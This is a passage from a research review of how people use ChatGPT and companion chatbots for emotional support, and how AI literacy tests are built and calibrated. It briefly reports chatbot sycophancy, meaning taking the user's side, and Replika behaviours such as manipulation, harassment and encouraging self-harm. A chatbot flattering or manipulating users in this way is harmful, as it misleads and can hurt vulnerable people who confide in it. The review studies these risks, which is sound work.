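Topic labels can also hide personal conversations. A user might ask ChatGPT for help writing to a brother who hasn't spoken to them since their father's funeral, and explain what happened. A classifier might label this conversation as writing, although the user has told ChatGPT something they might otherwise have told a friend.

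*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study with the same main title, searched 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for those that combined a personal disclosure with a concrete request. These grew over three years to at least a fifth of use. People who donate their conversations may differ from other users, and those with the most private conversations may be the least willing to share them.

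The results also depend heavily on what researchers count. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the share of participants who had treated ChatGPT as a companion in at least one exchange rose from around 40% after May 2024, when OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, to nearly 70% by mid-2025.

OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, a summary of research by Chatterji and colleagues, classifies 11% of use as "Expressing", which covers messages that neither ask for information nor request a task. The table compares these figures with Folk and Dunn's survey.

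| Source | What was counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | Messages about relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |
| OpenAI | Messages classed as "Expressing" | 11% |
| *How People Use ChatGPT*, four countries | Conversations that attach a personal disclosure to a request | A fifth or more |
| Folk and Dunn | Adults who reported social use of chatbots in the past four months | 26% to 30% |
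| *Bowling with ChatGPT* | Participants with at least one companion-like exchange | Nearly 70% |

These figures are consistent, because many people can have an occasional personal conversation with ChatGPT while most of their messages are about recipes, homework and emails. A low share of personal messages is therefore poor evidence that few users have such conversations. Even if many users do, they may not rely on them.

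Message counts also don't measure how much time people spend. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found that conversations about relationships and personal reflection tended to have more turns than requests for translations or images. Counting each conversation once would understate the share of time people spend on these topics.

### Heavy users

An average share also doesn't show how evenly personal use is spread. If 100 people each send 100 messages and 1.9% of the total (190 messages) are about relationships, each person might send about two, which would hardly affect anyone's social life. Alternatively, two people might send 95 each while the other 98 send none. Almost everything those two people say to the chatbot would then be personal, but the average would be the same.

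*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), a joint study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, examined how emotional use is distributed. It focused on two groups of people who used Advanced Voice Mode, which lets them talk to ChatGPT aloud. People in the first group had been among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day. The second group was a random sample of voice mode users.

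Researchers used a language model to check more than three million conversations for signs of emotion, such as expressions of loneliness, requests for support, affection and pet names. They did not read the conversations themselves.

Heavy users showed every sign more often than the random sample did, and some signs more than twice as often. The researchers then examined about 6,000 heavy users who spoke mainly English. Most of these people showed most signs rarely or never, for example in less than 1% of their conversations. The signs were common among the top tenth, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

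Heavy use and emotional use tend to go together, but they are distinct. Someone might spend three hours a day practising Spanish with the voice mode and never mention a feeling. A company that looked only at hours of use would flag both this person and someone who talks to ChatGPT every night because they have nobody else to talk to.

Phang and colleagues also received 4,076 survey responses. Only a minority of heavy users regarded ChatGPT as a friend, and the share was slightly smaller among other users. For about 400 people, the researchers could compare survey answers with conversations. Those who regarded ChatGPT as a friend more often showed affection, sought support and attributed human qualities to it. This suggests that the automatic labels detected real differences between users, although they may misclassify individual conversations.

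The survey appeared only on ChatGPT's website, while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones. People who talked to ChatGPT only on their phones therefore never saw the survey.

Phang and colleagues also tracked heavy users over time. For most, the share of conversations with signs of emotion stayed about the same or fell, but for a small group it rose steadily. This counts against the idea that heavy use usually becomes more emotional, at least over the three months studied. The researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT's behaviour or something in the users' lives caused the increase in the small group.

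Phang and colleagues found that most emotional signs were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT acted as a companion in 35.2% of voice turns, compared with 13.7% of other turns. Neither study randomised who used voice, so voice itself may encourage personal use, or people may choose it when they want company. Fang and colleagues did randomise who used voice in a four-week trial, and found that the mode had no significant effect on loneliness or dependence.

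If even one in a thousand of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users depended on it emotionally, that would be 1.2 million people. The real number can't be determined from conversation records alone, because they don't show whether a user who sounds lonely has friends or spends time with them.

### Users' accounts of help and harm

Users' accounts can reveal effects that researchers have not thought to measure. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) analysed Reddit discussions about seeking support from AI. People valued it because it was always available, did not judge them and did not make them feel like a burden. Some used it to practise for difficult conversations with other people. Others described becoming dependent on it or receiving poor mental health advice.

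Rehearsal is the use most likely to strengthen human relationships, and it has some experimental support. Dunn and colleagues asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and the other half talked to one about something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation, the Association for Psychological Science reports. The AI's positive tone did not affect how people rated the real conversation, even when it went differently from the rehearsal. This supports the practice hypothesis for a single conversation, but not yet for friendships over a longer period.

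Therapy-like use also features in many favourable accounts. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a study of posts on a large Reddit forum, 20% of posts about therapy were personal stories about a positive impact, compared with 4.9% of posts about companionship and 1.8% of all posts. One person wrote of ChatGPT, "it's so patient, and I've never felt so understood". People may be more likely to post about a dramatic improvement than about a conversation that made no difference, so these figures don't show how often ChatGPT helps.

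Posts about companionship were more than twice as likely as posts about therapy to complain that ChatGPT had recently got worse. This points to a risk that trials rarely cover, which is that a company can change or withdraw a product someone has become attached to. People also lose friends who move away or die, but a company can end thousands of these relationships on the same day. *From Reliance to Overreliance* reports that when an app called Soulmate shut down, users spoke of losing a relationship, and some reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping.

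Accounts from other forums are much more negative. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, studied posts from r/AIDangers and r/ChatbotAddiction. About 15% of the posts they sorted into themes were mainly about addiction, dependency or chatbots displacing relationships. Another 13% were about relapse, recovery and support from others. One socially isolated person described being addicted to AI for about a year, which ended in guilt and shame after the chatbot said something disturbing.

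People join a forum called ChatbotAddiction because they are worried about addiction, so those percentages don't describe chatbot users in general. The share of posts about dependency also depends on which forums researchers choose. If Zhu and colleagues had left out r/AIDangers, where many posts are about wider dangers from AI, that share would probably have been higher.

Even so, such material can show what kinds of harm exist. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2025) classifies harmful chatbot behavior using 35,390 excerpts of Replika conversations that people had shared on Reddit. Its categories include harassment, encouragement of self-harm and violations of relationship norms, such as manipulation. A loneliness questionnaire would not reveal that a chatbot had manipulated someone, and a person harassed by one might show no change in loneliness.

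*From Reliance to Overreliance* instead starts from what users do. It distinguishes emotional overreliance from relational harm. Emotional overreliance is reliance that has become compulsive or exclusive, or has reduced a person's autonomy. Relational harm is the damage that may follow, whether to the person's state of mind, a particular relationship or their wider social life. Heavy reliance on a companion and harm can each occur without the other.

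The researchers applied this taxonomy to chat histories that 110 adults donated from Character.AI and Replika, after removing those that consisted only of role-play. They looked for 14 behaviours related to overreliance. At least one appeared in 63.2% of the 114 chat histories, but only 9.8% of users' messages contained any. Twelve histories (10.5%) contained evidence of relational harm.

The gap between 63.2% and 9.8% exists partly because a chat history counts if it contains just one such message. If each message had a 9.8% chance of containing one of the behaviours, independently of the others, a history with 24 user messages would have a 92% chance of containing at least one. The 63.2% figure therefore depends heavily on how much people write, and a longer history is more likely to count even if the person is no more reliant.

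The harms often involved several factors together. Behaviours such as repeatedly seeking support were more concerning when the user was also distressed, deferred to the chatbot's judgment or lacked other people to turn to. "I need to talk to you" could come from someone having a bad evening or from someone who has stopped calling their friends. The surrounding conversation helps to distinguish them, but it contains only what the user chose to tell the chatbot.

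None of these percentages measures the share of companion users who come to harm. The researchers drew the histories from an earlier survey of 303 users, of whom 167 agreed to donate their data and 37 supplied only screenshots. People may have withheld their most painful conversations, making harm look rarer, or people with intense attachments may have been keener to take part, making it look more common. The donated histories can't show which of these happened.

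The most serious cases are too rare to measure in a sample of 110 people. In a lawsuit against Character.AI's developer, the mother of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III alleges that he became deeply attached to one of its chatbots and withdrew from offline activities before he died by suicide. Even if a court accepted every allegation, the case would establish that such harm is possible but could not be used to estimate how common it is.

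To estimate a rate, researchers would need to start with a representative group of users, whether or not they had a problem, and follow them over time. Automatic detection could make this practical. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, openly available language models detected 12 of the 14 behaviours satisfactorily in at least one set-up, although it is uncertain how well they would detect behaviours that only a few people in the sample displayed. Researchers could run such models on consenting users' conversations and ask the same people every few months how often they saw their friends.

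## How AI literacy is defined and measured

To find out whether chatbots do more harm to people who understand them poorly, researchers need a way to identify those people. They have published more than twenty questionnaires and tests of AI literacy. Almost all of these treat AI as a tool for work or study, so a high score is weak evidence that someone understands a chatbot they confide in.

### What the definitions cover

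In a widely cited 2020 definition, Duri Long and Brian Magerko described AI literacy as a set of competencies that let people evaluate AI critically, communicate and work with it, and use it as a tool at home, online and at work. They listed 17 competencies. One is the ability to identify AI's strengths and weaknesses, according to *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026).

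In 2021 Davy Ng and colleagues reviewed 30 studies and sorted AI literacy competencies into four parts. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) later used these parts to assess teachers. *GLAT* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2024) used them to build the Generative AI Literacy Assessment Test for university students, whose multiple-choice questions show what each part means in practice.

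| Part | A GLAT question asks |
|---|---|
| Know and understand | What a "token" is in a large language model |
| Use and apply | What to do when a customer service chatbot gives outdated information about company policies |
| Evaluate and create | What to do next with an AI summary of a research paper |
| Ethics | What could go wrong when AI screens job applications |

Both definitions could cover the social side of chatbots, since understanding AI could include knowing why a chatbot seems to care, and evaluating it could include doubting its flattery. But test writers have to choose what to ask, and Jin and colleagues' list of 25 concepts includes copyright, privacy and voice cloning but not flattery, attachment or companionship.

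The most relevant GLAT question is about how a large language model works. The correct answer is that it generates text by predicting the next word from the words before it. In a pilot with 200 students, 27% chose this answer, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing. Someone who knows it can partly explain why a model can write "I'm so sorry" without feeling sorry, but could still be unaware that chatbots tend to take the user's side.

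In *MAILS*, Carolus, Koch and colleagues (2023) came closer to the social side with the Meta AI Literacy Scale, a questionnaire in which people rate their own abilities, including managing emotions and resisting AI's influence. One sample statement in *Meta AI literacy scale* (Koch, Carolus and colleagues, 2024) is "I keep control over feelings like frustration and anxiety while doing things with AI". This describes the irritations of using a tool, so someone who feels miserable whenever their AI companion is unavailable could still give themselves the top score.

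Another statement is "I don't let AI influence me in my decisions". Someone swayed by a sycophantic chatbot might sincerely agree with it. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants often called sycophantic models fair or honest.

Researchers have developed separate questionnaires for trust in AI, reliance on it and dependence on it. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026), a review of these questionnaires, recommends keeping their scores separate from literacy scores. One reason is that researchers could not use a combined score to test whether literacy protects people. If a literacy score included dependence, people with low literacy would be more dependent by definition.

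A test of social knowledge is missing. Test-takers might read about a man who tells a chatbot his side of a quarrel and is told that he acted reasonably, then judge how strongly the chatbot's reply supports that conclusion. The best answer would be that it is weak evidence, because the chatbot heard only his side and chatbots often affirm whoever is talking to them.

### Ratings, tests, scenarios and tasks

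Researchers measure AI literacy in four main ways: self-report scales, performance tests, scenarios that show whether people notice risks, and practical tasks that show what people can do. Markus, Carolus and Wienrich (2025), in *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy*, developed a performance test for adults called the AI Competency Objective Scale (AICOS). Bogart, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*, used practical tasks in a US Navy robotics course.

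| Kind of measure | Sample | What researchers score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report scale (Meta AI Literacy Scale) | "I can operate AI applications" | The person's own rating, from 0 to 10 |
| Performance test (AICOS) | "What is a 'prompt'?" | Whether the person picks the right answer |
| Scenario survey (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues) | Someone cooking for a friend with a nut allergy asks a chatbot for nut-free recipes | Which failures and risks the person recognises |
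| Practical task (Bogart and colleagues) | Photograph and label objects, then train an AI system to find them | How accurate the resulting system is |

Self-report is the most common way to measure AI literacy because it is quick and people can't fail it. Verí reports that a review completed in mid-2024 found 13 self-report scales and only three performance tests. Carolus and colleagues defend self-ratings by arguing that people's belief in their own ability helps predict whether they will use a technology. Koch and colleagues found that people who rated their AI literacy higher also used AI more in everyday life, with a correlation of 0.34.

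The scale is therefore reasonable for predicting who will take up AI, but not necessarily who will misjudge it. The data came from 300 German-speaking adults surveyed on 3 and 4 November 2022, less than four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. About a fifth of them said they had never used AI.

To build AICOS, Markus and colleagues collected 282 questions from existing tests, online courses and other sources. They cut these to 107, tried them on 514 German-speaking adults and kept 51. Participants promised not to look up answers, and the survey software recorded when they switched browser tabs. The final test takes about 22 minutes. Markus and colleagues acknowledge that it measures knowledge, which is often only weakly related to behaviour.

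Scenarios come closer to the decisions people make. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues drew on publicly reported incidents to write 24 scenarios about a fictional chatbot, Waso, and gave one to each of 960 US participants. Participants were widely aware of failures visible in a chatbot's output, such as invented facts, but often unaware of failures that begin earlier, such as developers collecting or using data improperly. The researchers conclude that someone can use AI competently without knowing about these earlier failures.

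This format would suit social risks well. In one scenario, Waso could praise someone for cutting off a friend, and participants would then say what might go wrong. But because each participant saw only one scenario, the survey shows what a population notices and can't reliably score an individual. Scenarios can also lack a single right answer. After eight experts reviewed the set, the researchers recategorised two scenarios and accepted additional plausible failures for four others.

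Bogart and colleagues compared how well a general AI literacy test and scenario questions set in the Navy predicted performance on practical tasks. One example scenario was the effect of using engineers' vague repair reports as training data. Scores on the scenario questions correlated more strongly with the accuracy of the object-finding system in one task (0.61, compared with 0.43 for the general test). But the general test better predicted how well people collected and organised a set of images (0.51, compared with 0.39 for the scenario questions).

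Only ten people completed all the measures. In a group that small, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so these results can't establish which kind of test is better.

The most direct evidence would come from people's own chatbot conversations. *From Reliance to Overreliance* used donated chat histories to look for signs of dependence. Researchers could search similar records for signs of understanding, such as a user asking how an argument looked to the other person, or checking a chatbot's advice with someone else. But this method would miss users who had the same doubts and didn't type them.

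### How a test is calibrated

Counting correct answers treats every question as equally hard. Two people who each answer ten questions correctly get the same score, even if one person's questions were easy and the other's were hard. Calibration estimates how hard each question is, so researchers can account for difficulty in the scores.

The simplest model for this is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives the probability that a person answers a question correctly:

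P(correct) = exp(θ − b) ÷ (1 + exp(θ − b))

Here θ (theta) is the person's ability and b is the question's difficulty. Both use the same scale, where 0 is usually the average ability of the people who took the test. A person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly.

The AICOS question "What is a 'prompt'?" has a difficulty of −1.45, which makes it easy. Suppose one person has an ability of 1 and another an ability of −1, roughly a standard deviation above and below the average in Markus and colleagues' sample. Their chances are:

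- Higher ability: exp(1 + 1.45) ÷ (1 + exp(1 + 1.45)) = 11.59 ÷ 12.59 = 0.92
- Lower ability: exp(−1 + 1.45) ÷ (1 + exp(−1 + 1.45)) = 1.57 ÷ 2.57 = 0.61

On a harder question, with a difficulty of 1, the same two people would have chances of 50% and 12%. The gap between them grows from 31 percentage points to 38, so the harder question separates them better. A question that nearly everyone gets right or nearly everyone gets wrong reveals little about who knows more.

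Researchers estimate abilities and difficulties by giving the questions to several hundred people and using software to find the values that best fit their answers. As a rough illustration, if 81% of people of average ability can define a prompt, the odds of a correct answer are 0.81 ÷ 0.19, or 4.26. The question's difficulty is minus the natural logarithm of those odds, or −1.45.

The Rasch model assumes that every question separates strong from weak test-takers equally well, and that nobody gets a question right by guessing. Jin and colleagues found that a model that let questions differ in how well they separate test-takers fitted GLAT answers significantly better. Allowing for guessing as well did not significantly improve the fit.

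Markus and colleagues did allow for guessing in AICOS. On one of their hard questions, their model gives someone with an ability of −1 a 35% chance of a correct answer, almost entirely through guessing. The Rasch formula with the same difficulty would give 9%. (The "prompt" question needed neither adjustment, which is why the simple formula works for it.)

Researchers can also correct for guessing when they add up the score, as *The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing* (2025) did with the GLAT. The usual correction for questions with four options subtracts a third of a point for each wrong answer. Someone who guesses on all 20 questions can expect to get 5 right and 15 wrong, for a score of 5 − 15 ÷ 3 = 0.

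Calibration also shows whom a test measures most precisely. The GLAT is most precise at an ability of −0.8, so it is best at distinguishing among students who know somewhat less than average, which is useful for studying people with low literacy. AICOS is most precise slightly above average, at 0.47. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because 0 is the average ability of students on the GLAT and of an online sample of German speakers on AICOS.

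A well-calibrated test can still cover the wrong things. Twenty questions about technical jargon could fit the Rasch model perfectly without measuring whether someone would notice a chatbot flattering them.

### Self-ratings and test scores

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (a different team from the one that surveyed Character.AI users) checked whether people judge their own AI literacy accurately enough for a quick questionnaire to replace a test. In their study, 288 current and trainee schoolteachers in Taiwan rated 15 statements, such as "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices", from 1 to 5. They also answered 25 multiple-choice questions, most of which described a realistic teaching situation.

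The researchers removed questions that worked poorly and grouped the rest into three tested abilities and four self-rated ones. The table shows the correlation between each pair.

| Self-rating | Tested conceptual understanding | Tested evaluation of AI's capabilities | Tested practical and ethical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Use | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Evaluation | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
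| Ethics | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

Even the highest correlation, 0.24, is weak. Squaring it gives the share of variance that the two measures have in common, which is about 6%. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the share of low self-raters who also have low test scores is:

0.5 + arcsin(0.24) ÷ π = 0.5 + 0.242 ÷ 3.142 = 0.58

Of 100 teachers who rate their grasp of AI concepts below the median, about 58 test below the median and 42 test above it. If self-ratings were unrelated to test scores, the split would be 50 to 50. At the lowest correlation in the table, 0.07, it would be 52 to 48.

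The teachers also seemed to have little idea which parts of AI literacy they were better at. Those who rated themselves highly at evaluating AI did no better on the evaluation questions than those who rated themselves highly at using it (0.10 for both).

The correlation could be weak partly because short tests and questionnaires both contain random error. If the table shows correlations between uncorrected scores, a standard correction for unreliability would raise 0.24 to about 0.32, which is still far too low for one measure to substitute for the other.

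Zhang, Xiao and colleagues then looked for groups of teachers with similar combinations of scores and found six profiles.

| Self-ratings | Test scores | Teachers |
|---|---|---|
| High | Lower | 43 |
| Low | Near average | 59 |
| Average | Relatively strong | 47 |
| Moderately high | Similarly high | 40 |
| Near average | Near average | 99 (two profiles) |

They describe the first group as overestimating their competence and the second as underestimating it. They call the 47 teachers in the third row "balanced", although these teachers also rated themselves lower than their test results would suggest. On that reading, people who underrated themselves outnumbered those who overrated themselves by more than two to one.

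The researchers standardised all the scores, so "overestimate" means only that a teacher ranks higher among their colleagues on self-ratings than on the test. If every teacher in Taiwan thought they knew twice as much as they did, this analysis would not detect it. Whenever two measures are weakly correlated, some people must score high on one and low on the other, so finding these groups adds little to the correlations themselves.

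Other studies have found equally weak links between self-rated and tested AI literacy. Verí pooled three comparisons, with 2,765 people in total, and estimated a correlation of 0.055 (confidence interval −0.047 to 0.156). All three came from the same research programme and used versions of the Meta AI Literacy Scale, so the result may not apply to other questionnaires. The largest study had 77% of the weight in the pooled estimate, and its reported correlation and *p*-value don't match.

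Researchers disagree about whether a weak correlation between self-rated and tested AI literacy is a problem. Koch and colleagues reasoned that if the self-rated Meta AI Literacy Scale is valid, its scores should correlate highly with tests of AI knowledge. A year later, Markus and colleagues, two of whom had helped develop that scale, found a correlation of 0.04 between its short version and AICOS, a test of AI literacy. They counted this in favour of AICOS because they thought it showed that self-rated and tested literacy are separate.

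The questionnaire is better described as a measure of confidence than of knowledge, since the two interpretations can't both be right if it measures what people know. A survey that finds no link between self-rated AI literacy and dependence on chatbots therefore leaves open whether knowledge protects people from dependence. Confidence could itself be a risk if people who feel sure they understand AI are less likely to question what it tells them.

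### Performance with a real chatbot

Jin and colleagues tested whether the GLAT or a self-report scale better predicts how well people work with a chatbot. They recruited 83 students with backgrounds in medicine, nursing or other healthcare. Each student studied three charts about how nurses had worked together in a simulated emergency, wrote about 100 words on what the charts showed and answered six questions. The students did this once alone and once with new data and help from a GPT-4o chatbot.

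The researchers then used four measures together to predict how well each student scored with the chatbot. The table shows how many standard deviations the score changed when each measure rose by one standard deviation and the others stayed the same.

| Measure | Change in score with the chatbot | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at reading charts | +0.32 | 0.004 |
| GLAT score | +0.22 | 0.040 |
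| Score on the same task without AI | +0.10 | 0.367 |
| Self-rated ChatGPT literacy | −0.16 | 0.118 |

A difference of 0.22 standard deviations would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. Students who thought they were good with ChatGPT did slightly worse, but not significantly. Jin and colleagues didn't directly test whether one literacy measure predicted better than the other. A rough calculation from their published figures gives a *p*-value of about 0.01 for that difference, so the GLAT was probably the better predictor.

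However, the size of the GLAT's advantage is uncertain, as the results are compatible with a true effect of the GLAT score anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.43. Part of the effect may also reflect general ability, since people who do well on one multiple-choice test tend to do well on others, and the task included six multiple-choice questions. The researchers adjusted for students' scores without AI, but those scores barely predicted performance on an almost identical task, so they may have been too imprecise to remove differences in general ability.

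Self-reports can sometimes be a good guide to behaviour. Verí describes a 13-item questionnaire on critical thinking in AI use, which covers habits such as checking what an AI says. People who scored higher judged the truth of claims more accurately in a fact-checking task with a GPT-powered tool. People may be better at reporting what they usually do than at judging how much they know. If so, studies of social risk could ask users how often they discuss a chatbot's personal advice with someone else, rather than whether they feel AI literate.

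No comparable study has tested whether GLAT or AICOS scores predict how people respond to a chatbot's flattery or affection. Reading charts with an assistant benefits from some of the same caution, but students who double-check a bar chart may not think to apply that caution to compliments.

### Jargon, outdated questions and translation

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues object that parts of the GLAT are too technical for most schoolteachers. Some questions ask about tokens, the units of text a language model processes, or about retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. Someone who doesn't know these terms may still use a chatbot sensibly, so a low score could reflect unfamiliar vocabulary rather than poor judgment.

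The problem is hard to avoid. In one of Zhang, Xiao and colleagues' own questions, teachers must pick the classroom task that needs a chatbot with a high "temperature". They have to know that this setting makes a model's output more varied, or guess the answer because only one option involves creative ideas.

Student samples create a related problem. Jin and colleagues calibrated the GLAT on 355 university students, and Chiu and colleagues, whose test Verí also reviews, used pupils in grades 7 to 9. The AICOS sample was broader, but 38% were students, a fifth worked or studied in computing or data science, and older people were underrepresented. A question that is easy for these groups may be much harder for a retired person who regularly talks to an AI companion, and a test with too few easy questions can't separate people who know a little from people who know almost nothing. Verí reports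 that Markus and colleagues later produced a 12-question version of AICOS with reference scores from 2,131 German-speaking adults, and these make it easier to judge whether a score is low.

Test questions also go out of date. Bogart and colleagues first used 30 of the 31 questions from a test that Marie Hornberger and colleagues published in 2023, then dropped 17 as outdated, obscure or off topic. One relied on the idea that humans understand irony and AI doesn't, and another on the idea that humans are better at proving mathematical theorems, so a well-informed person would now get both wrong.

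The GLAT, published in 2024, has the same weakness. The "correct" answer to one question is that a language model is unlikely to summarise the latest market trends accurately in real time, because its data may be outdated. Many chatbots can now search the web, so someone who uses one every day has good reason to choose a different answer. Outdated questions are especially harmful in studies that follow people over several years, because scores could fall even as people's understanding improves.

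Translation can also change a question's difficulty. Suppose a translator has no everyday word for "prompt" and uses an obscure technical term, which raises the question's difficulty from −1.45 to −0.45. The chance that a person of average ability answers correctly would fall from 81% to 61%, even though people in both countries know the same amount about AI. To detect this, researchers have to calibrate each translation and check whether people of equal overall ability do equally well on each question across translations.

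Researchers have rarely tested whether AI literacy measures are valid across cultures. The mid-2024 review that Verí cites found no such tests for any of the 16 scales it covered. Jin and colleagues offered the GLAT only in English, and AICOS was available only in German when Markus and colleagues published it. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues had a native speaker translate their questions into Traditional Chinese and had one Taiwanese teacher try them out.

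These problems will matter even more for the media and AI literacy assessment that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) plans for the 2029 round of PISA, its international study of 15-year-olds. The assessment's questions will have to work in many languages and stay correct as AI changes rapidly. If some questions cover chatbots as companions and advisers, the results could also show how well teenagers in different countries understand the social side of AI.

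## Which groups know least about AI and which use chatbots for company

The people who know least about AI may not be the ones who turn to chatbots for company. For example, a retired man who knows nothing about AI may never open a chatbot, while a student who confides in one every night may understand AI better than most of her friends do. Population surveys can help to separate the two groups, but few of them properly test AI literacy. Most ask people whether they use AI or how much they think they know about it, and these self-ratings agree only weakly with test scores.

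### What Italian adults say they know

For *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides*, Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,906 Italian-speaking adults between May and August 2025. Participants rated six statements about "language technologies" (chatbots, machine translation and voice assistants), such as "I know the limitations of language technologies". The table shows how many people in each age group had used a chatbot in the past year, and those users' average self-ratings, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

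| Age | People | Had used a chatbot | Users' average self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 535 | 92% | +0.36 |
| 35–54 | 583 | 85% | +0.31 |
| 55–64 | 396 | 77% | +0.21 |
| 65 and over | 392 | 61% | −0.22 |

Self-ratings fell only slightly between the youngest group and people in their early sixties, then dropped sharply. The true age gap is probably wider, because non-users were most common among the over-65s and rated themselves much lower than users did. On the statement "I have a good knowledge of language technologies", non-users averaged −0.99 and users 0.06.

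About half of chatbot users (51%) and three quarters of non-users (76%) had no training in AI, not even an online tutorial. Of the 373 non-users, 40.5% did not know about chatbots or felt unable to use them. The rest had chosen not to use them or saw no need to.

Women's odds of using a chatbot were 60% lower than men's. After Savoldi and colleagues adjusted for experience with other language technologies, the gap was 5 percentage points among 18- to 34-year-olds and 17 points among people aged 65 and over. People with training rated their literacy higher than people without it did, but the difference was smaller among women. Women may have gained less from training, or they may judge themselves more harshly than men with the same knowledge.

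The participants were volunteers who found the survey through newspapers, social media and messaging apps. Among them, 69% were graduates, compared with about 15% of Italy's population, so Savoldi and colleagues argue that literacy must be even lower in the country as a whole. That is plausible, but 43% of the participants said they lacked a good knowledge of language technologies, slightly more than the 40% in a representative poll who said they lacked a good understanding of AI. The two questions differ, but the comparison gives no sign that the volunteers were unusually confident.

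The survey is also one of the few to compare AI literacy with the use of chatbots for company. Savoldi and colleagues asked chatbot users how often they used one for each of six purposes. People with training used chatbots more often for learning, creating content and finding ideas. But neither training nor self-rated literacy significantly predicted how often people used them for "personal leisure", which the researchers described as asking questions "for fun or companionship".

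People who feel competent with AI appear neither more nor less likely to use it for company, but the question behind this result combined company with fun. Someone who asks a chatbot for silly poems and a widower who talks to one every evening could both report regular leisure use. If competent people used chatbots more for fun and less competent people used them more for company, the two patterns could cancel out. In a separate list of activities, 10% of users chose emotional support and 23% chose personal advice. Those answers would allow a better comparison, but the paper's main analysis does not relate them to AI literacy.

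### The education gap in Europe

People with more formal education are much more likely to use generative AI. Across the European Union in 2025, 49% of people with a high level of education had used it in the past three months, compared with 26% with a medium level and 22% with a low level. In *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's*, Watanabe (2026) examined whether this gap is wide compared with those for earlier technology.

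Watanabe compared each country's AI use in 2025 with its internet use in the year when about the same share of its people were online. A direct comparison with today's internet use would be misleading, because nearly everyone is now online. In Spain, for example, 37.9% of people used generative AI in 2025, and 36.6% used the internet in 2003.

| Spain | Low education | High education | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
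| Generative AI, 2025 | 20.2% | 50.6% | 30.4 points |
| Internet, 2003 | 14.9% | 71.2% | 56.3 points |

In 15 of the 16 countries Watanabe could match, the gap in use between highly educated people and people with little education was smaller in percentage points for AI than for the internet. The median gap was 28.6 points for AI and 56.4 for the internet. Highly educated people were about 2.8 times as likely as people with little education to use AI, compared with 3.9 times for the internet. The difference in ratios is less certain than the difference in points, because it was no longer statistically significant when Watanabe left out countries matched to their first year of internet data.

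Part of the difference comes from who counts as having little education. The surveys start at age 16 and record only completed education, so the low group includes teenagers who are still at school and often use AI. In Czechia, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, people in this group used AI more than the overall population. The gap for AI was still smaller than the gap for the internet when Watanabe compared only people aged 25 to 54, or only those aged 55 to 74. But when the matching accounted for each population's education level, the difference between the two gaps shrank to about 10 points, and only seven or eight countries remained. Countries that took up the internet early, such as Germany, France and Sweden, could not be matched. Watanabe does not present the analysis as pre-registered, because nobody can check when he wrote the plan for it.

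These figures measure use, not literacy. A smaller gap in use is good for access, but it could also mean that people with little education are using AI before they have had a chance to learn its weaknesses. The surveys can't show whether that is happening.

### What children know

For *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), 1,204 US children aged 9 to 17 judged whether three statements about AI were true or false. The report is by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that studies children's use of media.

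| Statement, in brief | Answer counted as correct | Correct | Wrong | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots may learn from users' messages | True | 71% | 9% | 20% |
| AI can tell truth from falsehood | False | 35% | 42% | 23% |
| AI is responsible for the things it says | False | 32% | 40% | 28% |

Children who gave an answer to the second and third statements did worse than chance. On the second, 35% were right and 42% were wrong, so only 45% of those who answered were correct, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. Many children therefore seem to hold a definite belief that differs from the official answer, rather than having no idea.

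Some children may have good reasons for their answers. Current chatbots that can search the web often catch false claims, although they can also repeat them confidently. A child who has seen one correct a mistake might reasonably answer "true". Whether AI is "responsible" is partly a moral and legal question. Three statements are also far too few to measure any one child's AI literacy, and none covers flattery or whether a chatbot has feelings.

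Children who said they knew "a lot" about how AI works were barely more likely than children overall to answer the second statement correctly (37% compared with 35%). Boys were more likely than girls to say they knew a lot (25% compared with 15%), but no more likely to answer correctly. This makes it more plausible that Italian women's lower gains in self-rated literacy partly reflect modesty, though children in one country are weak evidence about adults in another.

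### How many people use chatbots for company

Before their month-long trial began, Kirk and colleagues asked 2,028 UK adults about their use of AI. The sample matched the UK census on key characteristics. A third (33%) had used AI for company, social contact or emotional support in the previous year, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT were the most common choice (68%), while 5% had used an AI designed for companionship. Counting only the users of companion apps such as Replika or Character.AI would therefore miss most people who use AI for company.

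Younger adults were more likely to have used AI this way. Each extra year of age multiplied the odds by 0.98, which looks trivial but adds up. Suppose 45% of 20-year-olds had done so. The estimate for 60-year-olds would be:

- Effect of 40 years: 0.98⁴⁰ = 0.45
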